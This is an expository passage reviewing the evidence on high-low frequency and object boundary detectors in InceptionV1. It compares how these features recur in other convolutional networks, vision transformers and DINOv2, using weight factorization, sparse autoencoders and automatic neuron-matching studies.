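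Polarity makes a single high-low frequency detector poor at this job, because the edge of an object is an edge whichever side is in focus. Mixed3b 345, a detector for vertical boundaries, avoids this limitation because it has strong positive weights from detectors of both polarities. To see the effect in the toy model, let d be the left difference minus the right difference. Detectors of opposite polarity then compute max(0, d) and max(0, −d), and their sum is

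max(0, d) + max(0, −d) = |d|

The sum is 1.4 for the first toy image, 1.4 for its mirror image and 0 for uniform texture. A nonzero sum indicates that the texture changes across a vertical line, regardless of which side is finer. When a bird is in front of a blurred hedge, its left and right edges excite different neurons in mixed3a but can excite the same neuron in mixed3b.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows the weights of four object boundary detectors in mixed3b (neurons 345, 376, 368 and 151) and groups their inputs by orientation, so that each group contains both polarities. In all four, the weights within each group are very similar. This is good evidence that these neurons ignore polarity, because training did not require any two of these weights to be equal.

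A vertical boundary detector could respond by mistake to a corner or a patch of clutter that includes some vertical frequency change. Negative weights from detectors for other orientations would reduce such responses, since they penalise boundaries where the object should continue unbroken. Schubert and colleagues describe this pattern in mixed3b 314, which they call a double boundary detector. It gets strong excitation where a boundary at a certain angle should be, and strong inhibition where a boundary would interrupt the object. It also responds to the orientation of the frequency change regardless of polarity.

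Object boundary detectors combine frequency with other cues. Mixed3b 345 also receives excitatory input from edge detectors, colour contrast detectors and neurons that respond to the ends of lines. Each of these cues can fail. An edge detector can respond to a stripe painted on a wall and miss a boundary between equally bright surfaces. A colour contrast detector has nothing to respond to in a black-and-white photograph. Line ends can show where an object interrupts a striped background, but many backgrounds have no lines. A change of frequency can also mislead, as with the watermark that excited mixed3a 136.

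A neuron that adds up these cues can respond to a boundary when some of them are absent, and it responds most strongly when several are present. This helps explain why a network would keep a feature as unreliable as frequency contrast, which only has to be informative in some of the cases where brightness and colour are not.

Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the strength of their connections to the detectors, to estimate how important boundary detection is among the detectors' possible uses. They measured strength by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which counts excitation and inhibition alike. Of the 20 most strongly connected neurons, 8 take part in some kind of boundary detection.

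That count supports the claim that boundaries are a major use, but it is not enough to show that they are "by far the primary" use. The other 12 neurons do something else, and the article does not compare the 8 with the share of boundary detectors in the whole layer. Among its other examples, mixed3b 276 responds to a texture that differs between centre and surroundings, and mixed3b 365 responds to an hourglass shape. The high-low frequency detectors contribute strongly to both, though mixed3b 276 also relies heavily on other texture neurons.

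The count also assumes that each neuron has one job. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, questioned this with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that describes a layer's activations as a combination of learned features. It approximates the list of activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where each dᵢ is a direction in the layer's activations, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature for the current image, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, which encourages it to find a few that each explain a lot.

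The neurons Gorton examined included mixed3b 376, one of Schubert and colleagues' four object boundary detectors. It responds to boundaries, but more strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder seemed to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector, both with the same orientation. To check what such features respond to, Gorton used photographs from ten levels of activation, not only the strongest.

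The result supports the view that mixed3b contains boundary detectors, but it makes the circuit harder to interpret. The weights from the high-low frequency detectors to neuron 376 could serve the general feature, the fur feature or both, and those weights alone don't show which. Gorton offers the split as an example, not as part of a systematic survey. The original autoencoder covered only one of mixed3b's parallel branches. When Gorton later trained one on the whole layer, no feature was confined to that branch, so the features found in one branch may have been incomplete.

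### Why weights across several layers can mislead

Researchers can estimate how the texture neurons in conv2d2 affect a boundary detector in mixed3b, skipping the high-low frequency detectors, by multiplying the weights of the layers in between, as they do to skip the bottleneck. The product is only an estimate because it accounts for the network's multiplication and addition but not for neurons replacing negative totals with zero.

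For boundary detectors, the omission removes almost all of the effect. Voss and colleagues use mixed3b 345 as their example. The conv2d2 neuron 89 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed mixed3b 345, exciting those of one polarity and inhibiting those of the other at the same position. These two contributions cancel in the expanded weights, so conv2d2 89 appears to have almost no influence on mixed3b 345.

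In the toy model, the boundary signal is max(0, d) + max(0, −d), which equals |d|. Without the two maximum operations, it would be d + (−d), which is zero for every image. The boundary detector responds equally to both polarities because negative values are set to zero, so a method that ignores this step cannot detect how the circuit works.

The same problem affects parts of the analysis in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. The factorization against conv2d1 skips a layer, so it relies on a linear approximation. Schubert and colleagues concede that this is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior" but think it gives a reasonable idea of how a change in an early neuron would affect a later one. The resulting error is probably limited for the detectors themselves, because the inputs from each group mostly push in the same direction at a given position. The measured tuning curves of the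 detectors and factors also agree with the approximation. Neither argument would justify skipping mixed3a in an account of mixed3b.

Factorization does not solve the problem, because its basic form, applied to a boundary detector, puts detectors of both polarities into one factor that is hard to interpret. *Visualizing Weights* suggests instead measuring influence on particular images, or finding the largest influence one neuron can have on another under any conditions.

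### Strong connections and missing interventions

Most of this evidence comes from the largest weights. A large weight shows that one neuron could strongly affect another, but the weight matters little if the input neuron rarely fires. Many small weights could also add up to something important, and Voss and colleagues admit that they do not know how much the small weights contribute.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, tested how well the size of a weight predicts its importance. They chose 60 convolutional neurons in each of several image classifiers, including Inception. They treated each kernel, the small grid of weights between one channel and another, as a single connection. For each neuron, they removed more and more of the connections leading to it, until only 0.1 per cent remained, and measured how well its activations on 2,000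 photographs still correlated with the original activations.

They compared different ways of choosing which kernels to keep. The simplest kept those with the largest weights. Others used gradients, which measure how much the target neuron's activation would change if an earlier value changed slightly. One of these methods scores a kernel by the average of

|a · ∂f/∂a|

where f is the target neuron's activation and a is a value that the kernel passes on. A kernel gets a high score only if it passes on large values and the target is sensitive to them. All three gradient methods preserved the neurons' behaviour better than choosing by weight size. In AlexNet, one neuron kept highly correlated activations with only 13 of its 12,864 kernels.

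Hamblin and colleagues did not study the high-low frequency detectors as a group, but their experiments make it more plausible that a small circuit can capture most of what a neuron does. They also weaken the case for ranking mixed3b neurons by weight, although that ranking concerns only adjacent layers. Weight size is a worse guide across several layers, because even a large weight matters little if its effect must later pass through a weak connection.

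A more direct test would be an ablation, in which an experimenter switches off the fifteen detectors and measures the effect on the neurons of mixed3b and on the network's classifications. No such experiment appears to have been published. If the account of mixed3b 345 is correct, switching off the detectors should weaken that neuron's response to a sharp object in front of a blurred background of the same colour and brightness, but have little effect on its response to a boundary between smooth surfaces of different colours. Ideally, the experimenter would try replacing the detectors' activations with zero and also with activations from other images, because the two methods gave such different results in Yavuz's experiment on capital cities.

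Another strong test of an explanation is to build the circuit by hand. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this for curve detectors in *Curve Circuits* (2021). They worked out how InceptionV1 detects curves, then set the weights of an artificial network on the same principles. Their artificial neurons responded much like the originals to synthetic curves of various sizes and orientations. Such a match is hard to achieve with a mistaken explanation, because a missing step would change the copy's behaviour.

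*Zoom In* listed handwritten circuits among the methods that researchers could adapt to high-low frequency detectors, but nobody seems to have published one. The HF-factor and LF-factor provide most of the design. A researcher could build texture neurons by hand, arrange them in the near-symmetric layout and compare the copy's tuning curves with those of the original detectors. Even without this test or an ablation, the detectors' weights and tuning provide good support for the explanation of how they are built, but their importance to the rest of the network is less certain.

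Two other experiments changed the training conditions instead. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 and forced half its neurons to come in sixteen rotated copies. The network classified photographs very poorly, but its equivalent of mixed3b contained both boundary detectors and curve detectors. The researchers saw this as a successful prediction of which features would form. The result supports their view that boundary detectors are a real family, but it does not test whether those neurons depend on frequency contrast.

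Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, changed the photographs to find out whether a network learns about high-low frequency contrast from a few especially helpful examples. To define the concept, they collected the ImageNet photographs that most strongly excited InceptionV1's detectors and mixed them with an equal number of random photographs. They then trained ResNet-18, a different classifier, on a tenth of ImageNet. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input, to test whether the network's layers contained the information needed to tell the two groups of photographs apart.

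Next, the researchers estimated how much each training photograph had contributed to the probe's answers, removed up to 10,000 of the most influential ones and retrained the network. The probe's accuracy did not change, so the information it used did not depend on a small set of photographs. This fits the idea that frequency contrast is common enough in photographs for a network to learn it from many of them.

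However, the test could have missed a moderate loss in the probe's accuracy, because it used only 20 photographs and each one counted for five percentage points. The probe might also have succeeded without using frequency contrast. Konz and colleagues point out that detecting boundaries in general may be enough, since most photographs that excite the detectors contain one. And a probe can find information that is present in a layer but never used by the rest of the network, so even a perfect score would not show that ResNet-18 relies on frequency contrast to recognise objects.

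## Evidence from other trained networks: where the detectors were found again

Konz and colleagues' probe did not settle whether ResNet-18 has high-low frequency detectors or only boundary detectors. The OpenAI researchers had already looked for the detectors directly in other image classifiers, and they reported finding them in every network they named. The detectors are therefore unlikely to be unique to InceptionV1, but the reports are brief and include little information about how common they are.

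### The matches and their depth

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows examples from three other networks next to the most similar detectors from InceptionV1. AlexNet is the 2012 classifier in which Entezari and Bair studied responses to blur. InceptionV4 is a deeper descendant of InceptionV1. ResNetV2-50 is a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. The exact angles vary a little, but Schubert and colleagues report that every network has its own family of detectors that covers the full circle of angles.

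A year earlier, Olah and colleagues had shown images of high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and VGG19, a plain stack of convolutional layers. They also wrote that "a couple low-level features", apparently these detectors and curve detectors, form in InceptionV3 and in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The same features had formed repeatedly in plain convolutional networks that the group trained from scratch on ImageNet. This repetition could rule out lucky starting weights as the cause, but the article does not give the number of networks or show any of their neurons.

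Schubert and colleagues point out that the detectors lie at similar depths in all four networks in the 2021 comparison. They define depth as a layer's position divided by the total number of layers. By this measure, InceptionV1's mixed3a and InceptionV4's Mixed_5a are at about 33 per cent, and AlexNet's Conv2D_2 and ResNetV2-50's B2_U1_conv2 are at about 29 per cent.

The agreement means little for AlexNet. Its 29 per cent corresponds to the second of seven layers, and the layers on either side would be at 14 and 43 per cent. The second layer is also the earliest that could contain the detectors, because the first applies its filters directly to the pixels and so has no texture measurements to compare.

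The percentages also depend on what counts as a layer. The 33 per cent for mixed3a fits a count of twelve layers, with each of InceptionV1's nine Inception modules counted as one. If each layer with adjustable parameters is counted separately, there are 22, and the detectors are in the fifth, 23 per cent of the way through.

Receptive field size is a better basis for comparison. A neuron in AlexNet's second layer responds to an area 51 pixels wide, close to the 43 pixels of a detector in mixed3a. Receptive fields in AlexNet's first and third layers are 11 and 99 pixels wide. The detectors in both networks therefore compare fine with coarse texture over areas of similar size, though AlexNet's design allowed few other sizes.

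### Single neurons and the same two components

All the matches are single neurons, so training itself produced their responses. Schubert and colleagues could have looked for weighted mixtures of neurons that behave like a detector, but that test would have been much too easy to pass. A layer with a few hundred varied neurons has so many possible mixtures that some would probably resemble a detector even if the network made no use of the pattern.

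The researchers also repeated their weight factorization on AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In each network, one factor's optimised image showed fine texture and the other's showed coarse texture. The layouts of the two factors were again nearly symmetric.

These results reduce the doubt about InceptionV1's bottleneck. In the other three networks, the researchers factorized the weights between neighbouring layers, without multiplying two stages of weights together, and the two components still appeared.

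The detectors respond similarly across the networks, and the factors suggest that all of the networks also build them as InceptionV1 does, from non-oriented texture neurons. This is a first step towards showing the matching weight patterns that Olah and colleagues had wanted as evidence for universality.

It is only a first step, partly because the researchers chose to extract two factors, so the number of factors is not a finding. The article also reports single-frequency tests for InceptionV1's factors but not for these networks, so their "high" and "low" labels depend on how the optimised images look.

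Only AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 have evidence from both visual matches and factorizations. InceptionV4 appears only in the visual comparison, and InceptionV3 appears only in the factorizations.

| Network | 2020 article | Matching neurons, 2021 | Weight factors, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Pictured | Conv2D_2, 29% depth | Yes |
| VGG19 | Pictured | No | No |
| InceptionV3 | In the text only | No | Yes |
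| InceptionV4 | No | Mixed_5a, 33% depth | No |
| ResNetV2-50 | Pictured | B2_U1_conv2, 29% depth | Yes |
| AlexNet trained on Places | Places365 models, in the text only | Three candidates | No |

### A network that learned from scenes

All these networks except the one in the last row learned from ImageNet, so the detectors could recur because the photographs were the same. The exception is a version of AlexNet trained on Places. It has the same architecture as the ImageNet version, but it learned from different photographs and was trained to label kinds of scene instead of mostly objects and animals. Schubert and colleagues found "some candidate high-low frequency detectors" in this network and showed three, which they labelled down-up, left-right and up-down.

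The three candidates are too few to count as a family. The down-up and up-down neurons form a pair of opposite polarity, but the left-right neuron has no published partner, and the article shows no detectors for diagonal boundaries. The article also calls the Places detectors "approximate" and gives no tuning curves or weight factors for them.

The result still makes it less likely that the detectors depend on ImageNet. It is much weaker evidence that they don't depend on photographs in general, since both collections consist of photographs. Landscapes could also have produced some of the candidates without any blur, because a smooth sky above textured ground is also a change in spatial frequency.

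Schubert and colleagues expect networks trained on most practical datasets to develop the detectors, but accept that a network trained on a sufficiently artificial one might not. A set of flat coloured shapes without texture would be an obvious example. The prediction is reasonable but loose, because it does not define "practical". Satellite images would be a good test. They have many practical uses, and everything in them is at nearly the same distance from the camera, so texture changes at the edge of a forest but focus does not. If a network trained on them developed the detectors, blurred backgrounds could not be the only cause.

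### What a search by eye leaves out

The researchers picked their examples by eye and knew what they were looking for. The 2021 article does not report how many detectors each of the other networks has, how many networks the group examined, or whether the search ever failed. Pairing the 256 neurons in AlexNet's second layer with InceptionV1's fifteen detectors gives 3,840 possible pairs, so the best few might look alike partly by chance. The article does not include a comparison with an untrained network, which would have shown how good accidental matches can be.

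The detectors in AlexNet are unlikely to be due to chance, because Entezari and Bair had already found similar neurons there by searching through image patches. Neurons that mainly preferred a boundary between sharp and blurred regions made up 14 per cent of the layer. This is a larger share than the detectors have in mixed3a, though the two research groups used different criteria. AlexNet is the best-supported case outside InceptionV1 because both groups reached similar conclusions by different methods.

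Even at face value, the list is short. Without the Places models and the unnamed plain networks, it contains five networks besides InceptionV1, all convolutional. If these five were a random sample and 45 per cent of all such networks lacked the detectors, all five would still have them about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. To bring that 45 per cent down to 5, about sixty randomly chosen networks would all need to have the detectors. The real sample is worse than random, because two of the five are descendants of InceptionV1 and all five were trained on the same photographs as it was.

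### Vision transformers and self-supervised models

Many newer vision systems are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list with information from all the others, a process called attention. A convolutional network instead slides small windows over neighbouring positions in layer after layer. Finding high-low frequency detectors in a transformer would therefore be evidence that the feature does not require a convolutional design.

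Transformers may have fewer high-low frequency detectors than convolutional networks. *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (2024) scored models by how much of the energy in their features lies at high frequencies, and found that transformers favored low frequencies more than convolutional networks did. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that attention gradually weakens fine detail as depth increases. Transformers could still contain the detectors, since their early layers may preserve enough detail to compare high and low frequencies.

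The clearest later example of these detectors comes from DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer, meaning it learned from images without labels. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to describe DINOv2's activations in terms of 32,000 directions, which they call concepts. They then identified the concepts that contribute most when a linear model estimates distances in a scene from those activations.

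The researchers tested what those concepts respond to by altering images to remove some depth cues and keep others. For example, one kind of blurring suppressed shadows, and a filter that kept only fine detail emphasised perspective. The concepts formed three clusters according to how these changes affected them. One cluster responded to perspective lines, one to shadows and soft shading, and one to abrupt changes in detail or texture. Fel and colleagues call the last "local frequency transitions" and cite the OpenAI work on high-low frequency detectors.

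This result is important because DINOv2 differs from InceptionV1 in architecture, training data and task. It also suggests another use for frequency contrast, as a cue to distance. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* had mentioned that possibility, noting that blur can convey depth in virtual reality.

But the resemblance is loose. The concepts are directions across many neurons, found in a search for depth cues rather than a survey of early layers. The clusters do not show that any concept has a preferred orientation or polarity. A concept that fires wherever detail changes abruptly, whichever side is finer, would be more like the boundary detectors in mixed3b than the high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a. Some of the depth-related concepts also combined several cues.

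DINOv2 may also be unusual. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares concepts across models and reports several for perspective and depth that fired only in DINOv2, including groups of objects at different distances and ground that slopes uphill. None concerns frequency contrast, but they are a reason not to assume that a depth cue in DINOv2 also exists in other transformers.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of transformer features. Kim and colleagues labelled about 6,600 sparse-autoencoder features, 200 per layer, across a supervised classifier, DINOv2, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Their main text lists edges, curves and low-frequency textures among the features that transformers share with convolutional networks. In the classifier's second layer, the tuning curves of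 the curve detectors together cover all angles. Kim and colleagues also traced one curve detector back through lines to colour contrasts, a circuit much like the one in InceptionV1. At least one family of oriented features therefore appears in both kinds of network and is built in a similar way.

The main text contains no equivalent test for high-low frequency detectors. This is weak evidence that transformers lack them, because Kim and colleagues acknowledge that labelling by hand may miss subtle concepts, and a sample can miss a small family. The paper's numbering implies that one late layer has roughly 2,700 features. If fifteen of them were high-low frequency detectors, a random sample of 200 would miss all fifteen about one time in three.

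Nobody seems to have published a dedicated search for these detectors in the early layers of a vision transformer, or any search for them in a generative image model, so we don't know how common they are in models from the past few years.

### A census of the detectors

To settle the question, researchers would need a definition of a detector that a program can apply to any neuron or direction in any network. The synthetic patterns from the InceptionV1 experiments could supply it. The program would first find the angle at which fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other excites a unit most. It would then record four responses, each averaged over small shifts of the pattern: A to the preferred pattern, M to the same pattern with its sides swapped, F to fine texture everywhere and C to coarse texture everywhere. For any unit that responds to the preferred pattern at all, a simple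 score would be

s = (A − max(M, F, C)) / A

A perfect detector responds only to the preferred pattern and scores 1. A neuron that responds to fine texture on the left and ignores the right scores 0, because it responds just as strongly when fine texture covers both sides. Both sides of each pattern would need the same average brightness and contrast so that ordinary edge detectors don't pass. Researchers should choose the passing score before seeing any results, and run the same program on untrained copies of each network to measure how many units pass by chance.

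Comparing networks by neuron counts alone could mislead, because a count can miss features that are spread over several neurons. Gorton used an autoencoder to find such features for curves in InceptionV1, and they fill gaps between the orientations of the known curve neurons. Some high-low frequency detectors might be missed in the same way. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the curve neurons and the autoencoder's curve features are all fragments of one continuous structure that represents a curve's orientation. If the same is true of high-low frequency detectors, InceptionV1's count of fifteen depends partly on how the network happens to divide the circle of orientations. Comparing how much of the circle each network covers, with separate results for neurons and directions, would then be more informative.

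Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder on InceptionV1's responses to images shown at 16 rotations, each with its mirror image. The method automatically grouped rotated versions of a feature into families. It also distinguished line detectors, which respond the same way after half a turn, from curve detectors, which need a full turn. High-low frequency detectors should also need a full turn. So far, Gorton has reported results only for mixed3b, the layer after the one containing the detectors.

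The choice of networks matters as much as the scoring. Training one architecture on ImageNet from many random starts would show the effect of chance, and training it on scenes, satellite images and untextured drawings would show the effect of the data. The program should train convolutional networks and transformers on the same images, some networks with labels, some without, and some to generate pictures. It should also test every layer, because the range of 29 to 33 per cent comes from only four convolutional networks.

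Software would not be a serious obstacle. *Prisma* (2025), an open-source toolkit, gives access to the activations of more than 75 image and video transformers and includes over 80 trained sparse autoencoders. Researchers would still have to check that their copies match the original models. Gorton compared a version of InceptionV1 for the PyTorch programming library with the original and found that small differences in one normalisation step significantly changed the model's behaviour.

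Finally, the published census would have to include failures. A trained network should count as a failure if it covers no more of the circle than its untrained copies do, even if a few of its neurons look convincing.

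## Evidence from automatic comparison of networks

The researchers who matched detectors by eye began with a description of the feature and looked for neurons that fitted it. Automatic comparison instead runs two networks on the same images, records how strongly every neuron responds, and looks for neurons that respond alike. It uses no description of high-low frequency detectors, so it cannot be biased towards them. No such study appears to have reported the detectors by name, but most had little chance of doing so, because they looked at other layers or published only a few examples.

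### Correlation between neurons

The basic measure takes neuron i in network A and finds the neuron j in network B whose activations follow it most closely:

m(i) = maxⱼ r(i, j)

Here r(i, j) is the Pearson correlation, the average over all images, and over all positions within them, of

(aᵢ − āᵢ)(bⱼ − b̄ⱼ) / (sᵢ sⱼ)

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the two neurons' activations, the bars mark their means and the s's are their standard deviations. A correlation of 1 means that the activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

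Dividing by the standard deviations is important for features that involve spatial frequency. Photographs contain more energy at low frequencies than at high ones, and *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) found that filters for low frequencies had much higher average activations. Without the division, neurons for coarse texture would dominate the comparison. Average activations can also differ between neurons that detect the same feature. One second-layer neuron for horizontal lines had an average activation of about 122, while similar neurons in two other networks averaged about 27.

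Li and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights. All four had nearly the same architecture as AlexNet, and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. For each neuron in the first network, the researchers looked for the best match in the same layer of the second. Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, but many did not, especially in later layers.

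| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so a second round of matching used mutual information, which measures how much one neuron's activation reveals about another's, whatever the form of their relationship. The results were similar. In the first layer, seven of the eight best pairs stayed the same.

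The second row matters most here, because both the OpenAI group and Entezari and Bair found their detectors in AlexNet's second layer. About 63 per cent of that layer's neurons had a match above 0.5 in a network with different starting weights, and the same share of the detectors should have one if they are typical of the layer. They may not be typical, because about 95 of the layer's 256 neurons had no such match and Entezari and Bair counted only 36 that mainly preferred a boundary between sharp and blurred regions. The figures therefore fit with all of the detectors recurring, or none. Li and colleagues did not name high-low frequency detectors among their matches. Their examples from this layer include groups of neurons for green objects and for red and magenta ones.

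A high correlation between neurons in two networks would not prove that they detect the same feature. In photographs, sharpness and brightness often change in the same places, so a high-low frequency detector in one network could correlate with an ordinary edge detector in another. A correlation search is therefore best used to find candidates to test with synthetic patterns.

### How a family can recur without matching neurons

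One-to-one matching can also miss a feature that is present in both networks. Suppose that each network has four high-low frequency detectors. Those in network A respond most when the fine texture lies at 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees from the centre of the receptive field, and those in network B when it lies at 45, 135, 225 or 315 degrees. If θ is the direction of the fine texture in an image, a detector with preferred direction φ responds with

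max(0, cos(θ − φ))

Both families cover every direction, so a later layer could use either to find boundaries at any angle. But if all directions are equally common, no neuron in network A has a correlation above 0.59 with any neuron in network B. A researcher who accepted only matches above 0.6 would conclude that B had none of A's detectors.

A linear map, which predicts each neuron in B from a weighted sum of neurons in A, repairs this. For the detector at 45 degrees, the prediction is

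(a₀ + a₉₀ − a₁₈₀ − a₂₇₀) / √2

When the fine texture lies at 45 degrees, a₀ and a₉₀ are both 0.71 and the other two are zero, so the sum is 1, which matches the real neuron's response. At 225 degrees the sum is −1, but the real neuron's response is 0. Over all directions, the sum and the real response have a correlation of 0.92, and replacing the sum's negative values with zero makes the prediction exact.

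The value of 0.59 also depends on the images. In photographs, most positions contain no change in frequency, and all eight neurons are silent there. If only one position in ten contained such a change, this shared silence would raise the best correlation to about 0.75, even with the same neurons. Detectors with narrower tuning curves would have lower correlations. Any fixed cutoff for a match is therefore somewhat arbitrary.

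Li and colleagues suspected a related problem, in which two networks devote different numbers of neurons to the same feature. If one network has six neurons for faces and another has five, a procedure that uses each neuron only once must pair the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron. The same would happen when matching a network that has fifteen high-low frequency detectors with one that has twelve.

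The researchers trained linear maps to predict each neuron in one network from neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, the penalised map used an average of only 2.5 neurons per prediction. Its error was 0.392, compared with 0.372 without the penalty. In the first layer, a map that used an average of 4.7 neurons per prediction worked well. Another method grouped similar neurons from both networks into clusters, and some of the first-layer clusters contained edge detectors for one diagonal or the other. So small groups of early neurons seem to recur even where single neurons do not. In the third to fifth layers, the maps predicted poorly even without the penalty, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand.

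The penalty matters because a map that can combine hundreds of neurons might reproduce the responses of a detector that the first network does not have. A stricter test for high-low frequency detectors would restrict the map to neurons that already pass the synthetic-pattern tests and measure its error on images not used to fit it.

### Rosetta neurons

Li and colleagues compared networks that shared one architecture, one task and one set of photographs. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) dropped most of these restrictions and compared eight models, including ResNet-50 classifiers, vision transformers and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images. Some had learned from category labels, some from captions and some from images alone. The researchers called neurons that recur across models "Rosetta neurons", after the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in three scripts.

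A GAN cannot take a photograph as input, so the researchers had it generate images and fed those to the other models. They resized the activation maps to a common grid and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, whatever the layer. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches. To find a feature shared by several models, they looked for a GAN neuron with such a partner in each of the other models.

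This procedure has no minimum correlation, so it could keep two detectors with slightly different preferred angles if nothing else matched them better. But edge and boundary detectors are ranked against each other, and a feature counts as shared by the whole collection only if it passes the test in every model. With about 1,600 generated images, the procedure typically kept around 50 concepts for each dataset, far fewer than the number of neurons in mixed3a alone.

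The surviving concepts include heads, hands, the colour red, contours and shading. The paper does not name high-low frequency detectors among them. A contour neuron is more like the object boundary detectors in mixed3b than like a high-low frequency detector, and it might not use spatial frequency at all. Because the list is so short, the detectors' absence is only weak evidence against their recurrence, especially as a GAN may not need a neuron that detects changes of texture to draw them.

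The researchers acknowledge that their method can pick up accidental correlations. In one example, neurons that usually respond to a dog's tongue responded in two models where the tongue would normally be, though the dog's mouth was closed. The method also failed on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, avoided the second problem by using diffusion models that generate an image in only one step. It matched neurons in the diffusion models with neurons in three families of vision transformers (OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio) across 50,000 generated images. A pair now counted only if each neuron was the other's closest match.

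The number of matches R grew with the number of neurons x according to a power law:

R = c · x^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

The vision models ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. With α = 0.6, that fifteenfold increase would multiply the number of Rosetta neurons by about five, so their share of all neurons would fall by about two-thirds. Language models followed the same pattern.

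Dravid and colleagues also ran the procedure on untrained networks, a control that the published searches for high-low frequency detectors lack. The untrained networks produced few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with model size. Recurring neurons therefore result mostly from training, not from the matching procedure. This makes it more plausible that high-low frequency detectors recur for a reason, but the counts do not show which features recur, and the transformer neurons in the study differ considerably from the early channels of a convolutional network.

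Dravid and colleagues explain the power law by supposing that a network has more features to represent than neurons. The features that reduce its errors most have neurons largely to themselves, and these features are the same across separately trained networks. The other features share neurons in combinations that differ between networks, which makes them hard to match. If this is right, whether high-low frequency detectors recur as single neurons depends on how much they reduce the network's errors, which researchers cannot determine without an ablation experiment.

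### Sparse autoencoders and shared dictionaries

If a feature is spread over several neurons, matching single neurons will underestimate how often it recurs. Suppose a feature accounts for only a tenth of the variance in each neuron that carries it, and the rest is unrelated to the feature. A dedicated neuron for the same feature in another network would have a correlation of at most √0.1, or about 0.32, with any of those neurons. One remedy is to use sparse autoencoders to find directions in each network and compare those instead of neurons.

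Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1. In mixed3a, the autoencoder had eight times as many features as neurons and covered only the branch with three-by-three windows, which contains the high-low frequency detectors. It therefore had a good chance of finding additional detectors at angles between those of the fifteen known neurons, as Gorton's work on mixed3b did for curves. But the paper does not name high-low frequency detectors. Gorton describes it as a very early report that offers examples, so the omission is only weak evidence that the autoencoder found none.

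One of those examples shows how directions can clarify a confusing neuron, mixed3b 359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error in the autoencoder's output, and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty for using many features at once. The double feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the features an autoencoder finds depend on a setting the researcher chooses. A comparison of two networks could therefore find differences that come from their autoencoders rather than from the networks.

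*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work and reported features that are spread across layers. It concluded that understanding the whole network would require interpreting the features automatically, which suggests that a full inventory of early vision was not yet close.

These autoencoders each describe a single network, so someone still has to match their features afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* trains one dictionary for several models at once. Each model i has its own encoder Eᵢ, which turns its activations aᵢ into a list of concept strengths z, and each model j has its own decoder Dⱼ, which turns that list back into activations:

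z = TopK(Eᵢ(aᵢ − cᵢ)) and âⱼ = z Dⱼ

The TopK operation keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, and cᵢ is a constant. At each training step, the program picks one model at random, encodes its activations and uses that encoding to reconstruct the activations of every model. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors. A concept therefore has the same number in every model, so nobody has to match concepts across models by hand.

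The researchers trained this dictionary on the final-layer activations of three transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP and an ImageNet classifier. It therefore could not capture high-low frequency detectors in the early layers unless their signals persisted to the final layer. A natural next step would be to apply the same method to early layers, which would not require anyone to specify the feature in advance. But the training is designed to favour shared concepts, and the joint dictionary contained some that separate autoencoders for the same models had not found. The separate autoencoders may have missed these concepts, or joint training may have made the models look more alike than they are.

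### Single neurons or directions

The use of sparse autoencoders rests on the view that a feature need not correspond to a single neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) stated that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding" and explained this mainly by superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. The directions overlap, but they seldom interfere if only a few features are active at once. A single neuron then takes part in several unrelated features and looks polysemantic, meaning that it seems to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example was an InceptionV1 neuron that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

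Cammarata disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata had worked on the original InceptionV1 research and helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata now considers that interpretation an error, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from those neurons, and attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's later layers to poor architecture and weak tools. In a version with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

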